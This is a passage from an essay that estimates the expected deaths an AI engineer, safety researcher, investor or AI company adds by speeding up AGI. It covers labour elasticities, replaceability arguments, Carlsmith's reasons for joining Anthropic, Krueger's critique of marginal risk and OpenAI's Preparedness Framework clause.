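The engineer's 21 minutes may shrink before the danger arrives. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the amount of research labour, λ is the elasticity, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It follows that reaching any given quality takes a fixed total of research, which is E^λ added up over time. The engineer supplies a little of this total early, so others have less to do later. But if the field is by then doing research four times as fast, they need only a quarter of the time to do what she did. Her 21 minutes become about five, and the 3,200 expected deaths become 800.

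*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of work that nobody needs to do twice, such as removing duplicated text from training data. A person who finds such an improvement saves someone else the work of finding it, but the next one is usually harder to find.

The head start lasts longer if AI systems do the research. Suppose they do all of it, and their research labour grows in proportion to software quality. An early improvement then also makes the AI systems better at research, so all later development happens 21 minutes earlier than it otherwise would have.

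AI systems already do a growing share of the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development done by AI, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. If AI systems supplied as much labour as all 10,000 people, the engineer would be one 20,000th of the total, and the expected deaths she adds would fall to 1,600. Chan and colleagues also estimate that, once AI reaches expert level, one company's computers could do the work of at least two million top researchers. As one worker among two million, the engineer would add 16 expected deaths.

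These figures assume that she and the AI systems do the same work. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* argues that AI's effect on research also depends on how severe the bottlenecks are. If progress depends on a task that only people can do, those who do it become more important as everything else speeds up. An engineer who directs a hundred AI agents may therefore add more than she did when she wrote all the code herself.

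### Unequal contributions

Staff are not equally productive either. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people are responsible for half of the progress. Each of them adds 50 times the average, or 160,000 expected deaths a year, while each of the other 9,900 adds about 1,600. An engineer who doesn't know which group she belongs to has a 1% chance of being among the 100, so her estimate is still 3,200. Even if she learns she is among the 9,900, her estimate only falls by about half.

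Some of the experts in the 80,000 Hours collection describe who might be in the first group. One singles out work on the likely bottlenecks to AGI, such as making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, and thinks the vast majority of student projects don't end up mattering much. Another worries about senior staff who raise money for an AI company or generate excitement about its results. These staff may not write any code, but they can bring in enough money to hire hundreds of people to write it.

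Researchers have occasionally guessed how much a particular piece of work changed the arrival date of AGI. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of the impact of RLHF, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, one participant guessed that AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The participant admitted to not having thought about it much. Another participant suspected a larger effect, because the release had started a race between Google and Microsoft. By the formula above, one to four weeks corresponds to between 1.5 million and 6 million expected deaths. An average engineer who brings AGI forward by 21 minutes a year would need roughly 480 to 1,900 years to have the same effect.

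### What an extra year is worth

The least certain input is how much an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk. Nobody has measured it, and one percentage point is only an assumption. It means the extra year would cut the original 10% risk by a tenth.

The value of a year may also depend on when it comes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects moderate progress on safety until AGI exists, then weeks or months of very rapid progress once researchers can study the real system. He expects progress to slow again after that, as they run out of easier problems. In some of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner and then pause before deploying it, so that people spend more of the available time on the most productive research.

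On this view, the engineer could lower the risk by speeding up the early work, if company leaders or governments used the time saved to make the pause longer. But she doesn't control the pause. Bostrom says intense competition currently drives the investment that brings AGI closer, and the same competition could make companies unwilling to pause when they reach it. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

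Two of the experts mention other possible benefits of speed. If AGI comes early, fewer companies may be able to build it. Heavy spending now could also leave less room for a sudden burst of spending later, giving people longer to study systems that are nearly as capable as AGI. If these effects meant that a year's delay raised the risk by half a percentage point, the engineer's 21 minutes would save 1,600 lives in expectation.

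### Lives lost by waiting

The formula so far leaves out the people who will die because AI's benefits arrive later. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If a successful AGI could prevent all of them, bringing it forward by 21 minutes would save about 2,500 people. With a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the expected number saved is about 2,200, which offsets most of the 3,200 deaths the formula gives.

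Both terms depend on the time gained, so one can combine them:

net expected deaths = time gained × (risk removed per year × 8 billion − chance of success × deaths prevented per year).

With the stipulated figures, this is

0.00004 × (80 million − 56 million) ≈ 1,000.

In expectation, the engineer's work saves as many people as it kills if an extra year of preparation removes 0.7 percentage points of risk. If the extra year removes less than that, the work saves more people than it kills in expectation, even though it brings forward a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

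Bostrom's own models imply more deaths from delay. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, with a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year. With 8 billion people, that would be 200 million deaths a year, and avoiding 21 minutes of delay would save 7,200 people. However, fewer than 1% of people die each year, partly because much of the world's population is young. If AGI is only a few years away, 62 million deaths a year is the better figure.

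Even that is probably too high, because it assumes AGI would immediately end almost all deaths, including those from accidents and old age. Bostrom expects near-AGI systems to reduce mortality slowly, because new medicines need clinical trials and take time to reach most people. If AGI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, the 21 minutes would save about 220 people, and the net figure would stay close to 3,000 expected deaths.

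Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, a catastrophe is far worse because they would never live, while a delay of 21 minutes would barely affect them. The engineer's work then looks harmful again unless speed makes a catastrophe less likely. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the paper doesn't present its focus on existing people as the correct moral view.

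### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. It counts only the expected deaths from lost preparation time.

| Input | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress from 1% more labour | 0.25%: 2,000 deaths | 0.75%: 6,000 deaths |
| Engineer's output compared with the average | Half: 1,600 deaths | 50 times: 160,000 deaths |
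| Pace of research when the danger arrives | 10 times today's: 320 deaths | Same as today's: 3,200 deaths |
| Risk removed by an extra year | 0.1 percentage points: 320 deaths | 3 percentage points: 9,600 deaths |

The engineer's own output makes the largest difference, a factor of 100, while the labour elasticity makes only a threefold difference, although economists have studied it more closely than anything else in the table. She would therefore learn more from assessing her own role honestly than from a better estimate of the returns to research.

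The first three inputs affect only how much the engineer speeds up AI, so they change the size of the harm or benefit but can't turn one into the other. Whether speeding up AI is good or bad on balance depends on how much risk an extra year removes and how many deaths a successful AGI would prevent.

### Safety work that adds capability

Safety researchers can speed up AI too. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn those models into products. It adds that managers can move safety staff to other work, and that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers. 80,000 Hours replied that even a job outside safety at one of these companies can be the best step for some of its readers.

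The acceleration formula can be used to compare the two effects. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety, with the same elasticity of 0.4. One of them adds 0.1% to the labour and speeds up preparation by 0.0004 of a year, or about three and a half hours. At one percentage point of risk a year, this prevents 32,000 expected deaths. If her work also speeds up capability by half as much as an average engineer's, it causes 1,600 expected deaths. The benefit is 20 times the harm, mostly because her field is a tenth the size of the capability field.

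This comparison assumes that preparation consists entirely of research like hers, but much of it may consist of passing laws, strengthening defences or reaching agreements between governments. If safety research supplies only a tenth of the value of preparation, she prevents 3,200 deaths and causes 1,600. If her method makes AI commercially successful, she could speed up its development as much as the most productive engineers do, and the harm would far exceed the benefit.

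Something like this may have happened with RLHF. One participant in the LessWrong discussion credited it with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of investment. Another thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was free and easy to use. Some safety work probably carries much less of this risk. One of the 80,000 Hours experts argues that aligning a language model makes it more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world, which many people see as the main source of danger.

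### A day, a year or a career

If the engineer works 250 days a year, each day of work brings AGI forward by five seconds and adds about 13 expected deaths. Ten years of work at the same rate bring it forward by three and a half hours and add 32,000 expected deaths. The expected harm is proportional to the time worked, so she can't reduce it by deciding one day at a time, even though the excuse sounds most convincing for a single day.

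The choice of period matters more when the effects are not proportional to the time worked. A day's work may achieve nothing if a training run is waiting for chips, while a year's work probably includes days when it speeds something up. One of the 80,000 Hours experts thinks that the skills a junior employee gains at an AI company probably do more good than her contribution to capability does harm. This can be true in her first year but no longer true by her tenth, particularly if she never leaves for the safety job she was preparing for. A long career also adds less than these figures suggest if AGI arrives halfway through it, because later work can no longer make AGI arrive sooner.

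The philosopher Säde Hormio argues that people should sometimes judge a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Her paper in Campbell and Torpman (2024), *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, describes villagers who each donate a cup of rice to a weekly feast. One villager often sings about the merits of donating but never gives any rice. Missing one week would hardly matter, but over time his conduct conflicts with the values he claims to hold. An engineer who campaigns for slower AI development at weekends but speeds it up during the week might have the same problem.

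Hormio says that her account gives only a reason that other considerations can outweigh, and doesn't settle what a person should do on a particular day. The engineer also can't use it to work out whether her pattern of work adds 13 expected deaths or 32,000. She still needs the estimate for that, and the natural period to use is however long she expects to stay in the job she is considering.

### New money and second-hand shares

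An investor speeds up AI most directly by buying new shares, because the company receives the money and can spend it on computers and staff. Suppose the industry invests $500 billion in a year, and 1% more money speeds up progress by 0.6%. An extra $1 million is one 500,000th of the total, so it gains about 38 seconds:

(0.6 / 500,000) × 0.01 × 8 billion ≈ 96 expected deaths.

This overlaps with the figures for the engineers whom the money pays.

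The LessWrong discussion gives a rough check. The participant who estimated the effect of ChatGPT guessed that raising AI investment by 2–5% for one year, about $10 billion at the time, would bring AGI forward by less than a week. At that rate, $1 million brings AGI forward by less than a minute and adds fewer than about 150 expected deaths. Another participant guessed that money aimed directly at AGI speeds its arrival three to five times as much as other AI investment, which would raise the investor's figure from 96 to between 290 and 480.

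If she buys her shares from another investor or an employee, the company receives nothing. The seller gets the $1 million and may spend it on a house or put it into another AI company.

Her purchase can still help the company slightly by raising the share price. A company with a higher share price can raise the same amount of money by selling fewer shares, and can pay its staff with fewer. Divestment, which means selling shares or refusing to buy them on moral grounds, is supposed to lower the price and so raise the return that new investors expect, which is part of the company's cost of capital.

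The financial economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen studied how much divestment changes companies' cost of capital in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). In their model, the change depends on the share of investors' wealth that takes part in the divestment, the share of the market that the targeted companies make up, and how closely those companies' returns follow the returns of other companies. They found that divestment at current levels changes the cost of capital too little to meaningfully affect companies' investment decisions.

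A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose investors expect shares to return six percentage points more than safe assets. Those who refuse to hold AI companies own 2% of all wealth, AI companies make up 20% of the market, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9 with the rest. The cost of capital then rises by about

6 × (0.02 / 0.98) × 0.2 × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.005 percentage points.

Divestment has a small effect because other investors are willing to buy the shares for a slightly higher return. Even if the holders of half of all wealth divested, the cost of capital would rise by only about 0.23 percentage points.

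The model fits large public markets better than it fits a private AI company with few possible investors, where one large fund's refusal might delay a funding round. An investor with $1 million rarely has that kind of influence. If her purchase of second-hand shares leads the company to raise one extra cent for every dollar she spends, the estimate falls from 96 expected deaths to about one.

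## When someone else would do the same work

The estimate of 3,200 expected deaths for a year of the engineer's work assumes that her job would stay empty if she refused it, but the company would look for someone else. If an equally good candidate would have taken the job, she can say that she makes no difference, however dangerous the job is. Replacement can therefore excuse people whose contributions are large.

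The standard example comes from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, and resembles Glover's weapons scientist. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He admits that he is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

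Williams thinks utilitarians have to tell George to accept, and have to find this answer obvious. By accepting, George would slow the research down, because the rival is so zealous. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, supposes instead that the rival would do equivalent work, so George's choice has no effect on the weapons.

Venkatesh calls this kind of replacement pre-emption. The expected-difference reply doesn't help here. Someone will do the job whether or not George accepts it, so his expected difference is zero.

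### How much of a job disappears

In real cases, replacement is seldom complete. Venkatesh's example is a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms must buy permits to emit carbon dioxide. If a household cuts its emissions, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms can buy the spare permits and emit the same amount. But some emissions need no permit, and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground, so a household that saves a tonne probably cuts total emissions by more than zero but less than a tonne.

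Labour markets work in a similar way. When an engineer leaves the field, employers have to pay slightly more to attract someone else. Some people then join who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, and some employers decide to manage with fewer staff. Let s be the percentage by which the supply of workers grows when pay rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which employers cut their staff. If the field employs N people and pay rises by a small proportion w, the two responses must together make up for the one missing worker:

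sNw + dNw = 1.

Employment falls by dNw, which is therefore

d / (d + s).

This is the formula for giving up chicken with the two elasticities swapped, because a worker withdraws supply and a shopper withdraws demand. With d = 0.5 and s = 1, employment falls by a third of a job when one worker withdraws, so the engineer's 3,200 expected deaths become about 1,070.

One resignation may not change anybody's pay. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives the same answer Norcross gave about chickens, that if a thousand extra workers have an effect, one has a thousandth of it in expectation. It also describes how much the effect varies between occupations. The table applies the article's estimates for someone joining an occupation to someone leaving one, and shows what the engineer's figure would be if her field were similar.

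| Kind of work | Jobs lost when one person leaves | Expected deaths from a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of licensed places, as in medical training | About 0 | About 0 |
| Skills that transfer easily, as in banking | Less than 0.5 | Less than 1,600 |
| Work that people strongly prefer, as in charities | 0.5 to 1 | 1,600 to 3,200 |
| Very specialised posts | Close to 1 | Close to 3,200 |

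An ordinary programmer at an AI company probably belongs in the second row, since many people have her skills and could move into the field. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a general range of 0.2 to 0.8 jobs in a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. For the engineer, that range gives 640 to 2,560 expected deaths.

Better data might not narrow the range much. 80,000 Hours cites one study that found the supply of nurses to a single hospital rises by 1.3% to 3.8% when pay rises by 1%, and a later study that found a rise of 0.1%. If d is 0.5, the first study implies that between 12% and 28% of a job disappears, and the second implies 83%. These estimates are also for individual hospitals, which can hire nurses from each other without changing the total number of nurses.

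### Where the replacement comes from

The same thing happens in AI. If the engineer's company replaces her with someone from another AI company, the other company then has a vacancy. It may fill that vacancy from a third company, and so on, until a post stays empty or someone joins from outside the field.

Suppose that an AI company leaves a vacancy empty 10% of the time, fills it from another AI company 60% of the time, and hires an outsider 30% of the time. If L is the number of jobs the field loses on average, then

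L = 0.1 + 0.6 × L,

so L = 0.25. The field loses a quarter of a job for each departure, although each company fills nine out of ten vacancies. The engineer's figure would be 800 expected deaths. (If the elasticities in the earlier formula describe the whole field, they already take this chain into account, so she shouldn't apply both discounts.)

The effect of the engineer's departure also depends on what the outsider would otherwise have done. If he would have built shopping websites, his move does little harm to safety. If he would have researched AI safety, the loss could be large, because on the earlier figures a year of such research prevents 32,000 expected deaths. A 5% chance of drawing someone out of safety research would add 1,600 expected deaths, twice as many as the engineer's departure prevents, unless someone replaced the safety researcher too.

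80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* makes the same point about accepting a job, which frees the runner-up to do something else that may be more useful. The engineer's next job also matters. If she moves to a rival AI company, she hasn't left the field, and if she moves into safety research, the good she does there could easily exceed the harm her departure prevents.

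### Scarce specialists and zealous rivals

Some employers would hire more people if they could find anyone good enough. 80,000 Hours gives the charity evaluator GiveWell and the trading firm Jane Street as examples. The supply and demand model doesn't apply to such employers, because they will hire nearly anyone who meets a minimum standard. If someone who meets that standard turns down a job, the employer ends up with almost one fewer worker.

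Even when the company can fill the post, the replacement may be worse. The person who gets an offer is usually the employer's first choice, and employers often report a large gap between the first choice and the second. Suppose, as before, that a third of the job disappears, and that the people who do the other two thirds are q times as productive as the engineer. Her marginal effect is then

3,200 × (1 − 2/3 × q).

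If they are 20% less productive, she adds about 1,490 expected deaths instead of 1,070. If they are 50% more productive, she adds none, and if they are more productive than that, AI development goes faster without her. On these numbers, George could say that his refusal would make matters worse only if his rival were more than 50% more productive. A replacement might also work equally fast but less carefully, which would increase the risk without any gain in speed.

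The excuse that someone else would do the same work is weakest for the most productive engineers. If an average colleague replaced an engineer who does 50 times as much, the number of jobs would stay the same, but 98% of her work would go undone. A junior employee with common skills is much easier to replace, and she has less to excuse because her work contributes less.

### An oversubscribed funding round

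The investor can make a similar argument when a company is offered more money than it wants. Suppose an AI company plans to raise $10 billion by selling new shares, and investors offer $15 billion. If she withdraws her $1 million, another investor will provide it. Her purchase then adds nothing to the company's budget, so the 96 expected deaths from the earlier calculation fall to zero.

The funding round is like an occupation with a fixed number of places, though its limit may be less fixed. A company that sees strong demand can raise more than it planned or charge a higher price for its shares. If a third of her money enlarges the round, 32 expected deaths remain.

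If her purchase shuts out the other investor, he still has his $1 million and may put it into new shares in a different AI company. If the chance of that is 30%, she adds about 29 expected deaths even if the original round would have been the same size without her. An investor whose reputation attracts others is harder to replace, since her withdrawal could turn an oversubscribed round into one that the company struggles to fill.

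### The assassin with a backup

A person can cause a harm even if someone else would otherwise have caused it. Suppose an assassin shoots a man while a second assassin waits to shoot him a moment later if the first does not. The first assassin has killed the man, even though he made no difference to whether the man died. The second has killed nobody, since he never fired.

80,000 Hours uses a similar example and notes that, under most non-consequentialist moral theories, it is wrong to harm someone even if another person would otherwise do it. On such a view, even if George is right that the weapons programme would go on without him, it can still be wrong for him to join it. The engineer is further from the harm than the assassin. She adds slightly to a risk that may never lead to harm, so a non-consequentialist has to show that her contribution is similar enough to the first assassin's shot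 to be wrong for the same reason.

A consequentialist has to accept that if the first assassin's shot changes nothing, the man's death is no reason against it. But nobody can be sure that the backup won't miss or change his mind. If there is a 5% chance of that, the first shot adds 0.05 expected deaths. Likewise, if the engineer thinks there is a 95% chance that others would do all of her work and a 5% chance that they would do none of it, she still adds 160 expected deaths.

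Venkatesh points out that such doubts can cancel out. George's rival might refuse the job, but he might also do more dangerous research, and George may need the salary more. Consequentialists can also appeal to indirect effects. According to 80,000 Hours, harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same. Williams thinks such effects are too weak to change the utilitarian answer about George. Utilitarians have to regard his bad feelings about the job as irrational if taking it leads to the best result, and George isn't prominent enough to set an example, though a well-known AI researcher may be.

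Williams's deeper objection is that consequentialism makes people responsible for whatever they could have prevented. If George refuses and his rival makes worse weapons, a utilitarian must hold George responsible for the difference. Williams replies that the rival would be carrying out his own projects, and that each person has a special responsibility for his own actions. This explains why "he would have done it anyway" sounds like a poor defence even when it is true.

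Williams's other example shows the difficulty with relying on that idea alone. Jim, a botanist, meets a captain who is about to have 20 prisoners shot. The captain offers to release 19 if Jim will shoot one himself, and the prisoners beg him to accept. Many people think Jim should, though Williams denies that this is obvious. If they are right, it can be permissible to do a terrible thing because someone else would do something worse. An AI developer might claim to be in Jim's position, but unlike the prisoners, the people whose lives it puts at risk haven't asked it to go ahead.

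Career advice has become more cautious about replaceability. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) argued that making a difference is often the dominant moral consideration in career choice. A writer on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog asked why MacAskill didn't count the harm that some lucrative jobs do, and guessed that replaceability was the reason. In 2015, 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, Todd and MacAskill (2017) concluded that a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if its benefits seem greater.

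### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He doesn't believe AI's medical and economic benefits currently justify any company building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways".

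Carlsmith doesn't accept every argument of this form. He rejects the version in which others will build the technology anyway and the speaker wants to be part of the action. The fact that others would build it shows at most that a company adds no danger, so the case for building has to rest on something the company would do better than its rivals. Carlsmith's examples include doing safety research, sharing evidence of danger with the public, and supporting good regulation. He is wary of counting on Anthropic to do these things if they would cripple its business. On balance, he thinks the world is better with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing otherwise.

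Carlsmith also argues that it is permissible to work for an organisation that does more harm than good if one's own work does more good than harm. He concedes that new employees should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing. But he knows people at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic whose work he considers beneficial and morally permissible. He relies mainly on this intuition about particular people to support the claim that such work is permissible.

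Replacement reduces the benefits of such work as well as the harms. In the earlier example, a safety researcher prevents 32,000 expected deaths and causes 1,600. If someone just like her would have done two thirds of the work anyway, she prevents about 10,700 and causes about 530, so the benefit is still 20 times the harm. But the smaller her net benefit, the more likely she could do more good elsewhere. Carlsmith says he is especially well suited to his role, which is a reason to think a replacement would do it less well.

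One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Carlsmith's post reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the arguments differently. The first commenter also complained, more specifically, that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against such companies, for example as a lobbyist or diplomat seeking an international treaty. That comparison is fair, because a job can do some good and still be worse than the alternative. Carlsmith does discuss and support efforts to restrain AI development, but he doubts that people outside the companies are always better placed to help. He also says that he might do more valuable work elsewhere, but he doesn't explain how he weighed his own options.

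*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more safety researcher is unlikely to substantially improve the odds of avoiding a catastrophe, and that AI companies' work is irresponsible overall. But if a small contribution to causing a catastrophe is too large to ignore, so is a small contribution to preventing one. Anyone who argues against joining these companies has to show that joining would do more harm than good, or that some other job would do more good.

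In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in a company whose models he might have to judge unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares, partly because he could donate some of the money and partly for his and his family's security, and to reconsider once he knew more about the job. Readers in both discussions also asked what would have to happen before Anthropic should leave the race, since the post says only that such a time may come. The question matters for anyone who justifies their work on the grounds that someone else would do it, because a rival may be ready to take over at every stage, however dangerous the work becomes.

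## What one more AI company adds

A rival ready to take over a company's work is itself dangerous. The strength of a company's excuse therefore depends on how dangerous its rivals are and what they would do if it left. In the stipulated case of five companies and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the average company's share of the risk was 2 percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths.

### Five companies that fail independently

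Suppose each of n companies causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others. Humanity survives only if none of them does, and the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one company fewer, the chance of survival would be (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The difference is what one company adds to the risk:

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − p)ⁿ = p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The company makes a difference only if it causes a catastrophe and none of the other n − 1 companies would have caused one. With five companies, the results are as follows.

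| Risk from each company | Total risk | Average share, in percentage points | Marginal effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2.1% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 41% | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 67% | 13.4 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 97% | 19.4 | 3.1 |

If each company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, two companies would rarely both cause one, so almost none of the harm one causes would have happened without it. If each has a 50% chance, then without any one company there is still a 94% chance that at least one of the other four would cause a catastrophe, and that company's marginal effect is less than a sixth of the average share.

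In the second row, which is the stipulated case, the company's expected difference is about 153 million deaths, only 4% below its average share. So a company that accepts the 10% figure and thinks the five companies would fail independently gains almost nothing by pointing out that its rivals are dangerous too.

The company's excuse is much stronger if its rivals are very dangerous. Suppose the company keeps its own risk at 1% while the risk from each of the other four rises from 1% to 50%. Its marginal effect falls by a factor of about 15, from 0.96 percentage points to 0.06, or from 77 million expected deaths to 5 million. The company has done nothing differently, but its excuse is stronger because its rivals have become more reckless. Likewise, its excuse would get weaker if they became more careful.

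### Shared flaws and hurried rivals

AI companies probably wouldn't fail independently, because they build similar models by similar methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their shared methods have a serious flaw. With the flaw, each company has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and without it, no company causes one. The total risk is then 9.7%, close to the stipulated 10%. But one company adds only 0.31 percentage points, a tenth of the 3.1 points in the last row. That is 25 million expected deaths, about a sixth of the average share per company.

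Leaving is less useful when the flaw is shared, but finding the flaw is much more useful, because a company that discovered it and persuaded the others to fix it would remove the whole 9.7%. This is a good reason to do safety research, but it justifies building the most capable models only if the company couldn't find the flaw without them.

Competition increases the risk that one more company adds. Suppose four companies each carry a 2% risk, which makes 7.8% in total. If a fifth company enters and all five then hurry their safety work, so that each carries a 2.5% risk, the total rises to 11.9%. The newcomer therefore adds 4.1 percentage points, or 330 million expected deaths, although dividing the total equally among the five companies would assign it only 2.4 points. Even if the newcomer's own models were perfectly safe, it would add 1.9 points by making the other four hurry.

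A 2023 essay in TIME makes a similar point with a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person reasons that Bob might sprint anyway and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, but his care does little good if his sprinting makes Bob sprint too.

A company can also make its rivals more careful. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and hoped it would start a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

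Suppose that without the careful company, its four rivals would carry a 2.5% risk each, or 9.6% in total. If it joins with a 2% risk of its own and brings each rival down to 2%, the total is still 9.6%. On these numbers, it has to cut every rival's risk by a fifth to cancel the risk it adds. The frameworks are some evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals, but they don't show that Anthropic made its rivals that much safer.

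A company's exit might also influence its rivals. One critic of Anthropic argues that if it shut down for fear of causing extinction, the public and the staff of other companies would take the danger much more seriously. A defender of the company doubts that the other companies would change much. In the stipulated case, one company's exit would lower the total risk from 10% to 8.1% if the other four carried on as before, or to 7.3% if it also reduced the risk from each of them by a tenth.

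### Krueger's criticism of "marginal risk"

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to companies reasoning about marginal risk at all. He describes marginal risk as how much worse a developer makes things, given that others are already building dangerous systems. He imagines a laboratory so careless with viruses that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He argues that the laboratory's conduct obviously doesn't become acceptable when it learns that another laboratory is just as careless.

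Most people would agree with him about the laboratory, but so would someone who counts only marginal risk, because the other laboratory reduces the first one's marginal effect only from 1% to 0.99% a month, which is too little to excuse it. The two ways of judging give different answers only when the rest of the field is so dangerous that a disaster is likely anyway.

One reader told Krueger that nobody makes the argument he was attacking, because people who build advanced AI think they are improving the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the acceptance of marginal risk as a standard concept in AI policy, whatever reasons particular people have for their work.

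He also doubts that dividing the risk among so few companies could make an unacceptable risk of extinction acceptable for any one of them. There are between three and ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so simple division leaves each with between a third and a tenth of the total risk. In the stipulated case, even a tenth would be 80 million expected deaths.

Another reader replied with a case in which simple division badly overstates one developer's effect. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Whichever gets there first decides the outcome, and its system has only a 10% chance of being safe enough. The chance of doom is

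(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%.

With two developers, it is

(1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%.

The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk, although an equal share of the total would be almost 30. The first developer alone would have brought the risk to 72%. The reader thought this was a terrible situation, and accepted that the calculation ignores the chance of coordination and the greater risk that someone breaks an agreement when more developers take part.

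Krueger agreed that his division was too simple, credited the reader with the point about overdetermination, and added a footnote to his post saying that the risks are partly overdetermined and also correlated. But he replied that the division is more accurate when the risk is smaller. That is true if each company adds its own independent chance of disaster, as in the table. In the reader's example, however, only the first superintelligence matters. Suppose each system has a 90% chance of being safe instead of 10%. The chance of doom then falls to 9.92% with three developers and 9.6% with two. The third developer adds 0.32 points, still only about a tenth of its average share, because someone else would almost certainly have built superintelligence anyway.

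So the reply shows that a company's marginal effect can be far below its average share even when the total risk is modest, but not that the effect is negligible. With 8 billion lives at stake, 2.88 percentage points of risk amount to 230 million expected deaths, and 0.32 points to about 26 million.

The same example gives a careful company a better argument than the excuse. Suppose the third developer is as likely as the other two to be first, but its system has a 50% chance of being safe. Its entry then lowers the chance of doom from 86.4% to about 76%, because it may beat a more dangerous rival. On these numbers, its entry helps if its own chance of failure is below about 81%, compared with 90% for its rivals. If its entry also makes the others hurry, its chance of failure has to be lower still.

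Anthropic's defender compared a company like Anthropic to a surgeon whose risky operation lowers a patient's overall chance of dying. The critic answered that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and nobody has asked for humanity's. The defender accepted that building frontier AI would be highly reckless if a company could remove the danger just by stopping. The defence therefore depends on what other companies are doing, as does the excuse of a negligible contribution.

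### Small steps that each pass

Krueger's most practical objection is that a company can pass a test of marginal risk at every step while the total risk keeps rising. If one large advance would add too much risk, the company can divide it into smaller advances that each add little. When several companies do this, the increases add up. In his example, ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, and the total rises by 10%.

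Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk. If five companies each release four models a year, they can add 2 points a year without breaking the rule, and reach the stipulated 10% in five years. Each new model passes because the rule compares it with a world that already contains all the earlier ones.

Krueger suggests that a lone developer could instead work under a limit on how fast it raises the risk. The developer would then gain nothing by dividing its work into smaller steps. With several developers, though, the limit would have to cover their combined rate, or adding companies would still add risk.

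Another solution is to keep the point of comparison fixed, as Anthropic already does in part. For example, its test for whether a model could help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons compares the model with the AI systems available in 2023. A rival's later release can't make Anthropic's next model look harmless on this test. But rivals can still affect what the company does once it decides a model is dangerous.

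### What OpenAI's framework allows

Under the marginal risk section of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer produces a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

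OpenAI's reason for the clause is that a rival's system without safeguards could greatly increase the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced this version, summarises the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

The reason is much stronger for misuse than for models that act against their developers' wishes. A terrorist who can already get full help from a rival's model may gain little from a second one. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a danger whatever the rival's model does, so weaker safeguards against this add a separate chance of disaster. OpenAI considers the two dangers separately when it selects safeguards, but the clause on marginal risk does not distinguish between them.

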